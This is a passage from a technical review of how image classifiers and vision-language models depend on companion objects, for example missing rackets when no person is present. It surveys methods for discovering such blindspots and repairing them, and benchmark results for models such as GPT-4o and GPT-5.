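$$c = \frac{e^{\text{yes}}}{e^{\text{yes}} + e^{\text{no}}}.$$

It keeps the objects with a matching score above 0.5 and checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. This reduces the risk of accepting a hypothesis only because the model wrongly matched a few images to it. On a benchmark of expert-described failures in object detection, an average of 73% of the ten highest-ranked examples belonged to the right group, compared with 63% for the best alternative.

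The descriptions of image regions mainly record what is visible, so they are unlikely to suggest a description like "a tennis racket with no person nearby", even though a sentence can easily express that absence. A language model would have to propose it from general knowledge. The matching model would then have to interpret "no person" correctly, an ability that NegBench and *NegVQA* found lacking.

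Asking about a person instead doesn't solve the problem with the method in its current form. Images of rackets without people would score near 0, and the method discards every image that scores 0.5 or below. Among the remaining images, errors would not rise with the score, so the method would reject the hypothesis. Replacing $c$ with $1 - c$, which measures how confidently the model answers "no", would fix this by turning a question about a person into a test for the absence of one.

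### Marking concepts as present or absent

CB-SLICE, the method of Konforti and colleagues, can state absence directly. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts and then compute the class from those predictions alone. For a bird, the concepts might include the colour of its bill and whether the background is a forest. CB-SLICE finds and describes groups of errors in three steps:

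1. It changes each concept's value in turn and measures how much the predicted class changes. It keeps the concepts with the most effect on the errors, up to ten per class in the experiments.
2. It takes only the images that the model got wrong and fits a Gaussian mixture to their scores on these concepts. Extra terms in the training encourage each group to share both the same true concepts and the same predicted ones.
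3. For each group, it finds the concepts whose change would most affect whether an image belongs to it, and marks each of these as present or absent.

The resulting descriptions include absences such as "no forest", "no black bill" and "no small size" for a group of land birds that the model mistook for water birds. Some of these can be restated as the presence of something else. Every picture's background is a forest, a bamboo forest, a lake or an ocean, so a bird with "no forest" behind it usually has water there instead.

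In one of the researchers' tests, a blindspot defined by absence arises from correctly labelled data. Each image shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and the model must give their sum. The researchers coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red, leaving only 25 uncoloured pairs of ones in the training data. An ordinary network then got 100% of the red pairs right but only 35.7% of the uncoloured ones. Two versions of the concept bottleneck model got 100% of the red pairs right and 0% of the uncoloured ones. COCO classifiers depend on people in the same way, though the setting here is much simpler.

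The test had one other known blindspot, pairs of twos, which were rare in training. For each blindspot, the researchers measured the fraction of the ten most typical images in the best-matching group that belonged to it, then averaged the two results. CB-SLICE scored 1.00 on one version of the model and 0.95 on the other. Since 1.00 is the maximum, all ten images for the uncoloured blindspot must have belonged to it on the first version. Across the concept models and the ordinary network, Domino scored 0.41 to 0.44 and Spotlight at most 0.05.

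This result is a weaker test of absence than it appears. CB-SLICE groups only errors, and the model made no errors on red pairs of ones. Every misread pair of ones was therefore uncoloured, so a method could find the group perfectly by detecting the two ones, without any information about colour. In a harder test, the model would also fail on some red pairs.

The comparison with the other methods is also not quite even. A standard measure of cluster quality determined the number of groups for most of the alternatives, giving Spotlight only two and Domino four to eight. CB-SLICE had 10 or 15, closer to the 17 kinds of image in the data. But simple clustering did badly even with up to 15 groups, so the number of groups can't explain the whole difference.

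CB-SLICE's main limitation is that it needs concept labels. It can report "no person" only if "person" is one of the labelled concepts, and Konforti and colleagues warn that incomplete or noisy labels may make it less effective. It also analyses a concept bottleneck model, so someone auditing an ordinary classifier has to train such a model or build one on top of the classifier.

If the companion object is labeled, much simpler methods can find blindspots defined by its absence too. HiBug2, another method in the comparison, checks combinations of up to three concept values, which can include absence, and keeps those with below-average accuracy. The version of COCO used for the discovery benchmark has labels for 79 types of object besides the target, so one can check each as a companion by comparing recall on the target with and without it.

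The difficulty is the number of combinations. There are 158 groups defined by the presence or absence of one object, 12,324 defined by two and 632,632 defined by three. "Frisbees without dogs or people" is one of the 12,324. Even if a classifier had no blindspots, testing the 158 one-object groups at the usual 5% level would produce about eight false alarms, so any finding needs checking on new images.

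### What people conclude from a group

When a method returns only images, the user has to describe them. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) examines how well this works by showing people the groups that discovery methods return and asking what they conclude. It found that a description can fit most of the images in a group even though the classifier does not do badly on all images that fit the description, and that different people formed different hypotheses from the same group.

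Someone who sees a group of pictures of cats wearing ties could describe the blindspot as "ties with cats", "ties indoors" or "ties without people". All three descriptions may fit every picture in the group, but they lead to different predictions about a tie on a hanger or on a person in an office. The pictures alone aren't enough to choose between them, and the cat is much easier to notice than the missing person.

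Groups that are too narrow can also suggest the wrong cause. Plumb and colleagues point to examples from the original tests of Domino, where the method returned men wearing glasses and smiling women, but the true blindspots were "people wearing glasses" and "smiling people". A user could reasonably conclude that the classifier treats men and women differently, although neither blindspot involved gender.

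Letting people explore the map themselves may work better than giving them finished groups. Plumb and colleagues could see several known blindspots on their maps as small clusters or odd shapes that a standard grouping method would be unlikely to return. A person can also draw a boundary around several separate areas and compare their images with the high-confidence ones, which makes a missing object easier to notice. However, the researchers already knew which blindspots earlier studies had reported, and they note that nobody has systematically compared such maps with fully automatic grouping.

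## Can the dependence be trained away?

Retraining can make a classifier less dependent on a companion object, but in most tests much of the dependence remains. The obvious remedy is to train on more photographs of rackets without people, but these are rare. Most repair methods therefore edit existing images or change how the classifier learns from the few available photographs without people.

### Making the target and the companion independent

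SPIRE, the software by Plumb and colleagues that finds dependences by covering objects, also tries to remove those dependences. It adds edited copies of training images until the companion's presence no longer helps predict whether the target is present, then retrains the classifier.

Their worked example has 200 images. Half contain the target, half contain the companion, and 90% of the images with the companion also contain the target. For rackets and people, SPIRE would make four kinds of copy:

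- images with both, with the person removed
- images with both, with the racket removed
- images with neither, with a racket added
- images with neither, with a person added

The method makes each edit with probability $(2p-1)/(2p)$, where $p$ is the share of images with the companion that also contain the target. Here $p = 0.9$, so the probability is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, and each kind of edit yields 40 copies from 90 images.

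| Group | Original images | Copies with an object removed | Copies with an object added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

A racket is now equally likely with and without a person. The editing traces don't help the classifier either. Half of the 80 copies with a grey box contain a racket, as do half of the 80 copies with a pasted object. If SPIRE only covered people in the images with both objects, every grey box would appear beside a racket, and the classifier could learn to predict a racket from the box instead of the person.

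An earlier repair by Shetty and colleagues removes either the target or the companion from each image at random. Applied to the same 200 images, it produces 90 images with both a person and a racket, 55 with only a person, 55 with only a racket and 110 with neither. A racket then appears in 62% of the images with a person and 33% of those without, so relying on people still helps the classifier predict rackets.

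SPIRE works less well for objects that rarely appear together, such as ties and cats. With $p = 0.1$ it again produces four groups of 90, but every image with an added object contains the target and no image with a removed object does, so the classifier could use the traces of editing as a new shortcut.

SPIRE aims for a mix of images that Plumb and colleagues call the balanced distribution. In this mix, the target is as common as before, but the companion appears in half of the images with the target and half of those without it. They also score classifiers on this mix, by reweighting the results on unedited photographs, because the dependence raises scores on ordinary COCO images. They chose one half rather than the companion's overall frequency to avoid extreme shifts. Dining tables appear in 76% of fork images but only 10% of COCO, so using 10% would change the ratio of fork images with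 tables to those without from 3:1 to 1:9.

On all of COCO, reaching this mix would take far too many edited images, so SPIRE settles for independence. For rackets and people, it adds the same number of copies, $\delta$, to the racket-only and person-only groups. In 100,000 images with COCO's proportions, $\delta$ must satisfy

$$\frac{2{,}970}{54{,}000 + \delta} = \frac{30 + \delta}{46{,}000 + \delta},$$

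which gives about 2,520. Rackets would then appear in about 5.3% of images, with or without a person. But about 99% of the images of rackets without people would be edited copies. Plumb and colleagues therefore tune the number for each pair, and may use as little as a tenth of it.

### Results on COCO

The researchers first tried SPIRE on the eight pairs of COCO objects for which they had induced a dependence by controlling how often the objects appeared together. When the association was strongly positive or strongly negative, SPIRE was more accurate on the balanced distribution than all five earlier methods. It also generally shrank both gaps the most. Most of the earlier methods helped only when the association was strongly positive. Of these methods, only feature splitting helped with negative associations, and its effect was mild.

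They then repaired all 29 patterns in the full COCO classifier at once, retraining only its final step. The table gives the average precision in this and their other main tests. The last column is the standard deviation of the change across training runs.

| Test | Before | After SPIRE | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, balanced distribution | 46.2 | 47.3 | 0.5 |
| COCO, ordinary images | 64.1 | 63.7 | 0.1 |
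| UnRel | 38.9 | 41.3 | 1.3 |
| SpatialSense | 20.3 | 20.7 | 0.5 |
| Runway or street, balanced distribution | 48.9 | 83.2 | 7.3 |
| Runway or street, ordinary images | 95.0 | 92.8 | 1.6 |
| Skin lesions, balanced distribution | 71.0 | 76.4 | 2.4 |
| Skin lesions, ordinary images | 78.3 | 78.8 | 4.9 |

For tasks with rare targets, the researchers average the size of each gap over many detection thresholds. On COCO, the average recall gap shrank by 14.2% and the average hallucination gap by 28.1%. These are relative changes, so about 86% of the recall gap remained. Average precision on the balanced distribution rose for 21 of the 29 pairs.

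The recall gap between rackets with and without people shrank by 31.4%, more than the average. If the gap at the usual threshold shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 45 points to about 31, and the classifier would still miss many more rackets when no person is present.

The researchers tested the repaired classifier, without further training, on UnRel and SpatialSense, two collections of photographs that show objects in unusual contexts. The gain on UnRel is fairly clear, but the gain on SpatialSense is smaller than the typical variation between runs. UnRel's pictures often contain an unexpected object, such as a dog riding a bike, so the gain there is better evidence that the repair helps when an unexpected object is present than when an expected one is missing.

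### Smaller gaps without better accuracy

The accuracy gap between two groups can shrink because the classifier gets better on the harder group or because it gets worse on the easier one. The racket classifier finds 86.6% of rackets in images with people and 41.2% in images without them, so it finds 63.9% in the balanced distribution, where half the rackets appear with people. Suppose a repair lowers the accuracy with people by 10 points and raises the accuracy without them by 10. The gap falls by 44%, from 45.4 to 25.4 points, but the classifier still finds 63.9% of rackets in the balanced distribution.

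A useless repair could close the gap completely by lowering accuracy on images with people to 41.2%. Plumb and colleagues make this point, so they report average precision alongside the gaps. Because a gap can shrink without a matching gain in accuracy, SPIRE could shrink COCO's gaps by 14% and 28% while improving average precision by only about one point.

### Runways and stickers

SPIRE worked much better on the classifier that uses aeroplanes to distinguish runways from streets. The classifier's average precision on the balanced distribution rose from 48.9 to 83.2, and the recall and hallucination gaps shrank by 82.1% and 75.5%.

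This is surprising because SPIRE could not control the editing traces here. Removing an aeroplane doesn't turn a runway into a street, so no edit can change the label. SPIRE removes the aeroplanes from every image that has them and adds one to every image that doesn't. Aeroplanes then carry no information about the scene, but the grey boxes left by removing them appear mostly on runways. A classifier that learned to look for grey boxes would gain nothing on the unedited test photographs, so something else must explain the improvement. The dependence may be easier to train away here because the task involves one companion rather than 29 patterns, and because a runway looks quite different from a street even without an aeroplane.

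The skin experiment used a classifier that separates malignant from benign lesions and relies partly on brightly coloured stickers beside them. The dataset has no outlines of the stickers, so the researchers divided the images into small regions, grouped these by colour and labelled the groups by hand. This method found 86.7% of the stickers, and 99.0% of what it marked as stickers was correct.

The collection has too few malignant lesions with stickers to measure accuracy on them reliably, so Plumb and colleagues had to test on edited images. Average precision on the balanced distribution rose by 5.4 points and the recall gap shrank by 20.5%, but they caution that the edited images may have influenced both results. They still count the repair as an improvement because average precision on ordinary images rose by 0.5 and the hallucination gap shrank by 39.0%, and neither result depends on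 edited images. The rise in average precision has a standard deviation of 4.9, so it is indistinguishable from no change. The smaller hallucination gap alone is weak evidence of a better classifier, because feature splitting shrank that gap by 61.0% while lowering average precision on ordinary images from 78.3 to 70.7.

Another version of SPIRE needs only labels for whether a person is present, not outlines. It trains a simple classifier to detect people from the embedding, then shifts each image's embedding until the classifier's prediction flips. For rackets, this reduced the hallucination gap by 44.9% but the recall gap by only 9.1%. Editing the images reduced the recall gap by 31.3% in the same test, so shifting embeddings did less to fix the blindspot defined by absence.

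### Splitting the embedding in two

Feature splitting, by Singh and colleagues, works without edited images or outlines. It randomly divides the numbers in the embedding into two halves. When a training image shows skis without a person, the method replaces one half with its recent average and doesn't update the weights attached to it, so the classifier must learn from that image using only the other half. For all other images the classifier uses both halves, so it can still use people as a cue when they are present.

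Images of skis alone are rare, so the method also gives them more weight in training. The weight is the square root of the ratio of images with the companion to images without it, which is about 8.7 for skis and people in COCO.

On the 20 COCO targets with the highest bias ratios, feature splitting raised mean average precision from 24.5 to 28.8 on images without the companion object. On images with the companion, it barely changed, from 66.2 to 66.0. Simpler methods made similar gains on the first group but lost more precision on the second. Giving the rare images ten times the usual weight raised the first score to 30.4 but lowered the second to 60.8. Leaving out every training image that contained both objects raised the first to 28.4 but lowered the second to 28.7.

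Gains varied widely among the 20 targets. Skis gained 24.2 points and skateboards 19.5, together about half of the total gain. Both usually appear with a person. The other 18 targets gained a little over 2 points each on average.

An independent repetition found less benefit. In *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, feature splitting lowered the score on images without the companion for 10 of 15 pairs of animal attributes. In the original experiments, it had raised the score for "long leg" from 18.5 to 29.1 and for "tree" from 36.5 to 55.0, but in the repetition both scores fell slightly. These are attributes rather than objects, so the result doesn't contradict the gains for skis and skateboards.

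Feature splitting also did poorly when Plumb and colleagues tested it on the full COCO classifier. Average precision on the balanced distribution fell from 46.2 to 44.7, and both gaps grew on average, though they shrank slightly for the typical pair. They suggest that the method becomes less suitable as the number of pairs increases. It relies on the assumption that half of the embedding can be used for objects out of their usual context and the whole embedding for objects in context. A frisbee photographed with a dog but no person is in context for one pair and out of context for the other, so the same split of the embedding can't suit both pairs.

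### When a repair makes another cue matter more

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with UrbanCars, a set of composite images. Each shows a car against a background, with another object pasted to the right of the car. The classifier must distinguish "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates.

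The two cues are independent within each kind of car, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the training images. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives a total of 8,000 images, so 20 of them have two misleading cues.

Li and colleagues measure three gaps, each comparing accuracy on one group of images with accuracy on the usual mix. The background gap uses cars with a misleading background and a helpful object, the object gap uses the reverse, and the combined gap uses cars for which both are misleading. A negative gap means accuracy is lower than on the usual mix.

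| Training | Labels used in training | Accuracy on the usual mix | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| DI | Background | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| DI | Object | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| DI | Both | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

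Group DRO focuses training on the group with the highest error, and DI trains separate final layers for different values of the cue. With labels for one cue, both methods nearly closed that cue's gap but more than doubled the other cue's gap. Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one cue strengthens reliance on the other. DI nearly closed all three gaps only when it had labels for both cues, and its accuracy on the usual mix fell by almost 9 points.

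The single-cue gaps probably overstate how much the reliance grew. The object gap uses only cars with a helpful background, which offsets the misleading object in the standard classifier. A classifier that ignores the background loses this offset, so its object gap is larger even if it relies on the object just as much. Averaging over helpful and misleading backgrounds avoids this problem. With that averaging, accuracy on cars with a misleading object is 57% for standard training, 54% for Group DRO with background labels, and 69% for DI.

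Some repairs do seem to strengthen the dependence they don't target. SUBG discards images until the groups are the same size. When it uses object labels, accuracy on cars with a misleading background falls from 55% to 32%, by the same calculation. Similarly, training DI with background labels lowers accuracy on cars with a typical background and a misleading object from 86% to 68%.

Methods that try to infer the cues without labels have a related problem. After one pass through the training data, the standard classifier's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were a little over 70%. A method that infers the misleading cue from an early version of the classifier therefore finds mostly the background or mostly the object, depending on how long that version was trained.

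Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of edit, such as swapping the background or the object. Another layer estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the final layers' answers accordingly. The method reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7% accuracy on the usual mix. But someone has to name the cues in advance. UrbanCars is also a favourable test because its pictures are already cut and pasted, so the edits hardly stand out.

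UrbanCars also replaces the companion object instead of removing it. A truck without a cow has a fire hydrant or a stop sign beside it, which counts as evidence for the wrong class. UrbanCars therefore tests blindspots defined by presence.

### Repair methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have improved on these results but have not solved the general problem. *Sebra* (2025) needs no labels for either cue. On UrbanCars, it reduced the background gap to 6.5 points, the object gap to 7.8 and the combined gap to 17.3. It raised accuracy on cars with two misleading cues from 28% with standard training to 75%, but lowered accuracy on the usual mix from 97.6% to 92.5%.

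Methods designed for one cue still struggle with two. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a comparison of repair methods, finds that Group DRO and two others underperform on UrbanCars for this reason. Methods given labels for the cues generally did best on the worst-performing group. *MiMu* (2025) notes that UrbanCars also fixes the position and size of its cues, which vary in ordinary photographs.

*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) includes a test on COCO images in which sports and kitchen objects act as misleading cues. With sports cues, the method's accuracy was 83.8% on unbiased images and 83.9% on images where the cue conflicts with the label. With kitchen cues, it was 83.2% and 82.4%. The small differences suggest that little dependence remained, at least on this specially chosen part of COCO.

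Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, use pairs of images that should receive the same answer, such as a car with and without a change of the object beside it. They subtract one embedding from the other in each pair and find the directions in which these differences are largest. They then remove those directions from every embedding before training the final layer:

$$z' = (I - P)z.$$

Here $z$ is the original embedding and $P$ picks out its component along the directions to remove. On UrbanCars, combining pairs that vary the background with pairs that vary the object gave higher worst-group accuracy than either kind alone. For rackets, pairs with and without a player could make the embedding less sensitive to whether a player is present or absent. But noisy pairs also differ in features useful for classification, so the method may discard information about the racket itself.

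Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, question whether corrections late in a network come too late. They run a classifier on an image and on a copy without the cue. At one layer at a time, they replace the part of the network's internal state at the cue's location with the corresponding part from the copy. They measure how much of the cue's effect this undoes:

$$W_l = \frac{\text{original score} - \text{score after replacement at layer } l}{\text{original score} - \text{score of the copy without the cue}}.$$

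A value near 1 means that the replacement undoes nearly all the effect. The value falls in later layers because the cue's influence has spread beyond its original location. Wang and Lu conclude that a correction at a fixed late stage may change the final answer without removing the accumulated dependence. Their repair, Evidence Reset, chooses a layer before the influence spreads and replaces the cue's part of the internal state with an estimate of what it would be without the cue. At test time, the method needs a mask showing where the cue is. In a picture of a racket with nobody beside it, there is no person to mask, so the method has nothing to correct. SpuFix, the correction for ImageNet, has a similar limitation.

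### What repair implies about the cause

If removing the correlation from the training data shrinks a recall gap, the classifier probably relied on the companion. The evidence is stronger if accuracy on the target alone also rises, as it did for rackets. In the induced COCO pairs, classifiers retrained with grey boxes also became less sensitive in most comparisons when a different image editor replaced the removed object with plausible background, so they had not merely learned to ignore grey boxes.

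However, SPIRE not only changes the correlation but also adds many more examples of rackets without people, so the improvement could partly come from the extra examples. One could test this by enlarging the training set while keeping the association the same. If the recall gap stayed large with three times as many examples of rackets without people, a shortage of such examples would be an unlikely explanation.

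Most of the runway classifier's gap disappeared, which suggests that its dependence on aeroplanes caused most of it. The racket result is harder to interpret because about two-thirds of the gap remained. People may account for more than a third of that gap, since SPIRE retrained only the final step, and the earlier layers may already have mixed information about the person with information about the racket. Edited pictures may also be poor substitutes for real rackets on shelves and fences. Alternatively, the rackets photographed alone may be harder to see.

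## Do models that combine vision and language fail in the same way?

Models that combine vision and language are trained on far larger and more varied collections than COCO, which may include many more rackets on shelves and fences. In tests of models released up to 2025, they still miss objects more often when the things that usually appear with them are missing, and more often report objects that aren't there when those things are present.

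### From a list of classes to a question

A model that combines vision and language usually has an image encoder, which turns the picture into embeddings, and a language model, which uses the embeddings and a question to generate an answer. To test whether the model can detect toasters, researchers ask "Is there a toaster in the image?" and count "yes" as a detection. This test needs no confidence threshold, but the wording of the question can change the answer, so researchers often average the results over several phrasings.

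Recall, the recall gap and the hallucination gap mean the same as in the classifier tests. The false detection rate is the share of images without a toaster for which the model answers "yes".

Recall and the false detection rate need to be read together, because some models give the same answer to almost every question. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models 2,000 yes-or-no questions about COCO images. Chameleon-7B answered "yes" to 99% of them, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" to all of them.

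A question also names the object, so a model can answer from general knowledge without using the picture. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced pictures of ordinary scenes with noise. Eight models still averaged over 95% on common-sense multiple-choice questions about those scenes.

### How SpurLens finds companion objects

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing What's Not There*, built SpurLens to measure both gaps for many objects. For each target object, it works as follows:

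1. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear with the target. Further questions to GPT-4 remove any that are part of the target or that almost always accompany it.
2. An object detector called OWLv2 searches every image for each proposed companion. The image's score is the detector's highest confidence in that companion, or 0 if it finds none.
3. SpurLens ranks the images by this score and takes the 50 or 100 at each end.
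4. The model under test answers three versions of the yes-or-no question about each image.
5. SpurLens computes the gap between the two ends and keeps the companion with the largest gap.

The researchers used the dataset's labels, not a detector, to determine whether the target was present, because a detector might itself depend on companions. They also checked the rankings by eye and discarded those in which the detector had failed. For example, GPT-4 proposed "liana", a climbing plant, as a companion for howler monkeys, but OWLv2 marked the women in the pictures because Liana is also a woman's name.

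This procedure tends to exclude the most severe cases, such as rackets and people, because its first step is meant to filter out companions that are nearly always present. The COCO benchmark for discovery methods tends to exclude them too, because it needs 100 images of the target without the companion.

### Recognition without the companion

The tests on COCO covered four models from 2024. All figures are percentages averaged over the target objects, and the gaps were calculated before rounding.

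| Model | Recall with companion | Recall without | Recall gap | False detections with companion | False detections without | Hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.5 | 81.5 | 12.9 | 11.7 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.2 | 94.8 | 82.0 | 12.9 | 16.1 | 3.0 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.3 | 81.5 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 2.8 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6 | 69.7 | 17.9 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 8.8 |

On 100 ImageNet classes, the recall gaps were 5.9 to 16.7 points and the hallucination gaps 4.3 to 17.4.

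Some of the failures closely resemble those of the COCO classifier. When GPT-4o-mini was shown several ties without a suit, it mentioned "a collection of ties" but still answered that there was no tie. A feeder was the companion with the largest hallucination gap for LLaVA on the target "bird", and feeders also misled ImageNet classifiers. But the models differ more from one another than classifiers usually do. For example, the companion of "snowmobile" had a large effect on LLaVA and almost none on Qwen2-VL.

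The recall gaps overstate the dependence because SpurLens reports the largest of many gaps. With recall near 90%, two random groups of 100 images differ by about 4 or 5 points, and the largest of 16 such differences will often exceed 8. Hosseini and colleagues measured this effect by ranking the images at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap. On COCO, these gaps were 8.4 to 10.6 points, more than half of every recall gap in the table.

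HardImageNet, a collection of 15 ImageNet classes with strong companions, avoids this problem because its creators ranked its images before these tests. With that ranking, the four models had recall gaps of 5.8 to 12.1 points. This is better evidence that the effect is real, although images at the two ends of the ranking may also differ in the target's size or visibility.

The hallucination gap has similar support. The researchers compared random COCO images from the target's broad category, such as kitchen objects, with random images from other categories. They did not search for the most misleading companion object, yet the models reported the absent target three to five times as often in the related images (2.6–9.6% against 0.5–3.1%).

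### Changing the prompt

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to reduce the dependence by changing the prompt for three of the models. They measured recall on HardImageNet and false detections on Spurious ImageNet, whose pictures show spurious objects without the target objects.

Taking the majority answer to three versions of the question helped slightly. Asking the model to describe the most prominent objects first had a much larger effect, but it reduced false detections while increasing missed objects. For LLaVA, false detections beside the companion fell from 12.5% to 5.6%, but recall without the companion fell from 85.2% to 72.0%. Its recall gap nearly tripled, from 6.2 to 17.3 points. A plausible reason is that the model leaves an unexpected object out of its description and then gives an answer that agrees with the description.

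A third prompt told the models to look for key details and to be careful with misleading backgrounds. It raised the rate of false detections for all three models, to 24.6% for LLaVA.

### Is the image encoder responsible?

The dependence could come from the image encoder, the language model or both. To test the encoder alone, the researchers averaged Qwen2-VL's embeddings of the patches in each HardImageNet picture and trained a simple classifier for each class on these averages. The classifiers had an average recall gap of around 6 points, about the same as the full model's, so the researchers conclude that the encoder is largely responsible.

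The experiment does not support a conclusion that strong. The simple classifiers learned from HardImageNet images, in which targets and companions appear together, so they could have learned the dependence there. The gap also shrank as the training set grew. The result does show that a model without a language component can have a gap this large.

In another experiment, the researchers dropped the patches that covered the target before the encoder processed them. On COCO, three models still reported the target in 34–39% of images with the companion and about 15–17% of those without it. These rates are far higher than those for real photographs without the target. The researchers attribute this to the unfamiliar input, but the missing patches also follow the target's outline, and its shadow or reflection may remain in the image. The difference between images with and without the companion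 is therefore more informative than the rates.

### Misleading objects in everyday questions

SpurLens starts from a target object and looks for objects that appear with it, while *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from a model's mistakes. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and got 11,225 wrong. It then judged that a spurious correlation could explain 1,717 of these errors, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.

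For each of the 194 cases, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, keeping the question and the correct answer the same. For example, if an umbrella had led the model to call a sunny day rainy, they generated sunny scenes with and without umbrellas. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature.

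With groups of ten, the threshold is fairly easy to pass by chance. A model that is right 80% of the time on both groups would pass it about 8% of the time, and each case had three models that could do so.

Only 41 of the 124 correlations in SpuriVerse (33.1%) are object co-occurrences, such as when the model describes a person walking with ski poles as skiing. In the largest category (37.1%), the most prominent thing in the picture distracts the model. All 124 involve something present in the image that harms the model's performance. A co-occurring object whose removal lowers accuracy would fail the check, so SpuriVerse can't contain a blindspot defined by absence.

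The table gives the accuracy of seven of the 15 models tested. The newest, o3 and o4-mini, date from spring 2025.

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
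| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original questions. This is less surprising given that every question had already misled GPT-4o, and similar models are likely to make similar mistakes. On the generated pictures, which give a somewhat fairer comparison, o3 was still 35 points less accurate than on ordinary questions.

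Asking models to name possible spurious features and then ignore them did help, unlike the warning in the SpurLens tests. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 25.0%.

### Training on some correlations and testing on others

Yang and colleagues also trained two models on generated pictures for most of the correlations and tested them on the held-out 20%. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 41.6% to 80.0% for Llama-3.2-11B and from 35.2% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama and from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen. Mixing ordinary questions into the training reduced both the gain and the loss.

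The researchers suggest that the models learned to avoid shortcuts and attend to the whole scene. The models may instead have learned only to avoid the answer that the scene suggests, since that answer was wrong in every training picture. This could also improve their results on unseen correlations, but they would then do worse on ordinary questions, where the suggested answer is usually right. Testing the trained models on matched pictures without the misleading feature would help to separate these explanations.

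### Unexpected objects and newer models

*ORIC* includes newer models from 2025, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B. For questions about present objects, *ORIC* gives GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects in a COCO image, asks it to predict whether a smaller object would be there, and keeps the smaller objects for which GPT-5 predicts "no". For questions about absent objects, *ORIC* uses CLIP to find a similar image and chooses the absent objects that best match it.

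Li and colleagues compared these questions with questions about randomly chosen objects.

| Model | Recall, random objects | Recall, unexpected objects | False detections, random absent objects | False detections, expected but absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5% | 71.9% | 3.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0% | 74.3% | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| InternVL3-9B | 80.9% | 68.8% | 2.2% | 18.3% |
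| Emu3-Chat | 67.3% | 48.8% | 2.7% | 18.8% |

GPT-5 missed a prominent train in one picture of an office and reported a nonexistent ball in a picture of a baseball field. *OODBench (2026)* suggests that models miss objects like the train because training mostly links words to the main objects in a picture, so they may learn less about objects that have little to do with the scene.

Small size explains some of the misses, since 45% of the objects in *ORIC* are small. But GPT-5's recall was lower on *ORIC* than on POPE, an older set of yes-or-no questions about COCO, for objects of every size. The drop was 10 points for small objects, 17 for medium ones and 10 for large ones. Missing labels could inflate the number of false detections, because an object that suits the scene may be present but unlabeled. This effect is probably small, since a manual check of 150 questions about absent objects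 found only three faulty ones.

An unexpected object differs slightly from a target without its companion. A train in an office lacks its usual surroundings, and the desks and computers around it also count as evidence against a train. In the manual check, 61 of 150 questions about present objects depended on which objects usually appear together. Most of the others depended on the scene as a whole.

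Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-HalBench*, came closer to isolating the companion's effect by replacing one object in a COCO photograph with an unlikely one and asking about another object that remained. In nine models from 2024 and 2025, recall of the remaining object fell by 1.8 to 8.1 points, including 3.6 for GPT-4o and 8.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models also became 0.2 to 10.2 points more accurate about absent objects that usually accompany the replaced one. The edit otherwise keeps the photograph the same, but it can damage neighbouring objects, and it adds an unusual object as well as removing the companion.

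Models also struggle with generated pictures of strange scenes, though less than the headline scores suggest. In the study by Lin, Su and colleagues, the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60% on pictures that defy common sense and 86% on normal ones, while people scored 96% on the strange pictures. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six questions about it correctly. If errors were independent, 60% would correspond to about 92% per question and 86% to about 98%. The questions also cover colour, number and position, so the scores don't measure recognition alone.

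*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models (2026)* describes a bedroom picture in which Gemini 3 Pro reported a teddy bear that wasn't there. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered "no". One picture can't show how often either model makes this mistake.

### Absence, presence and scale

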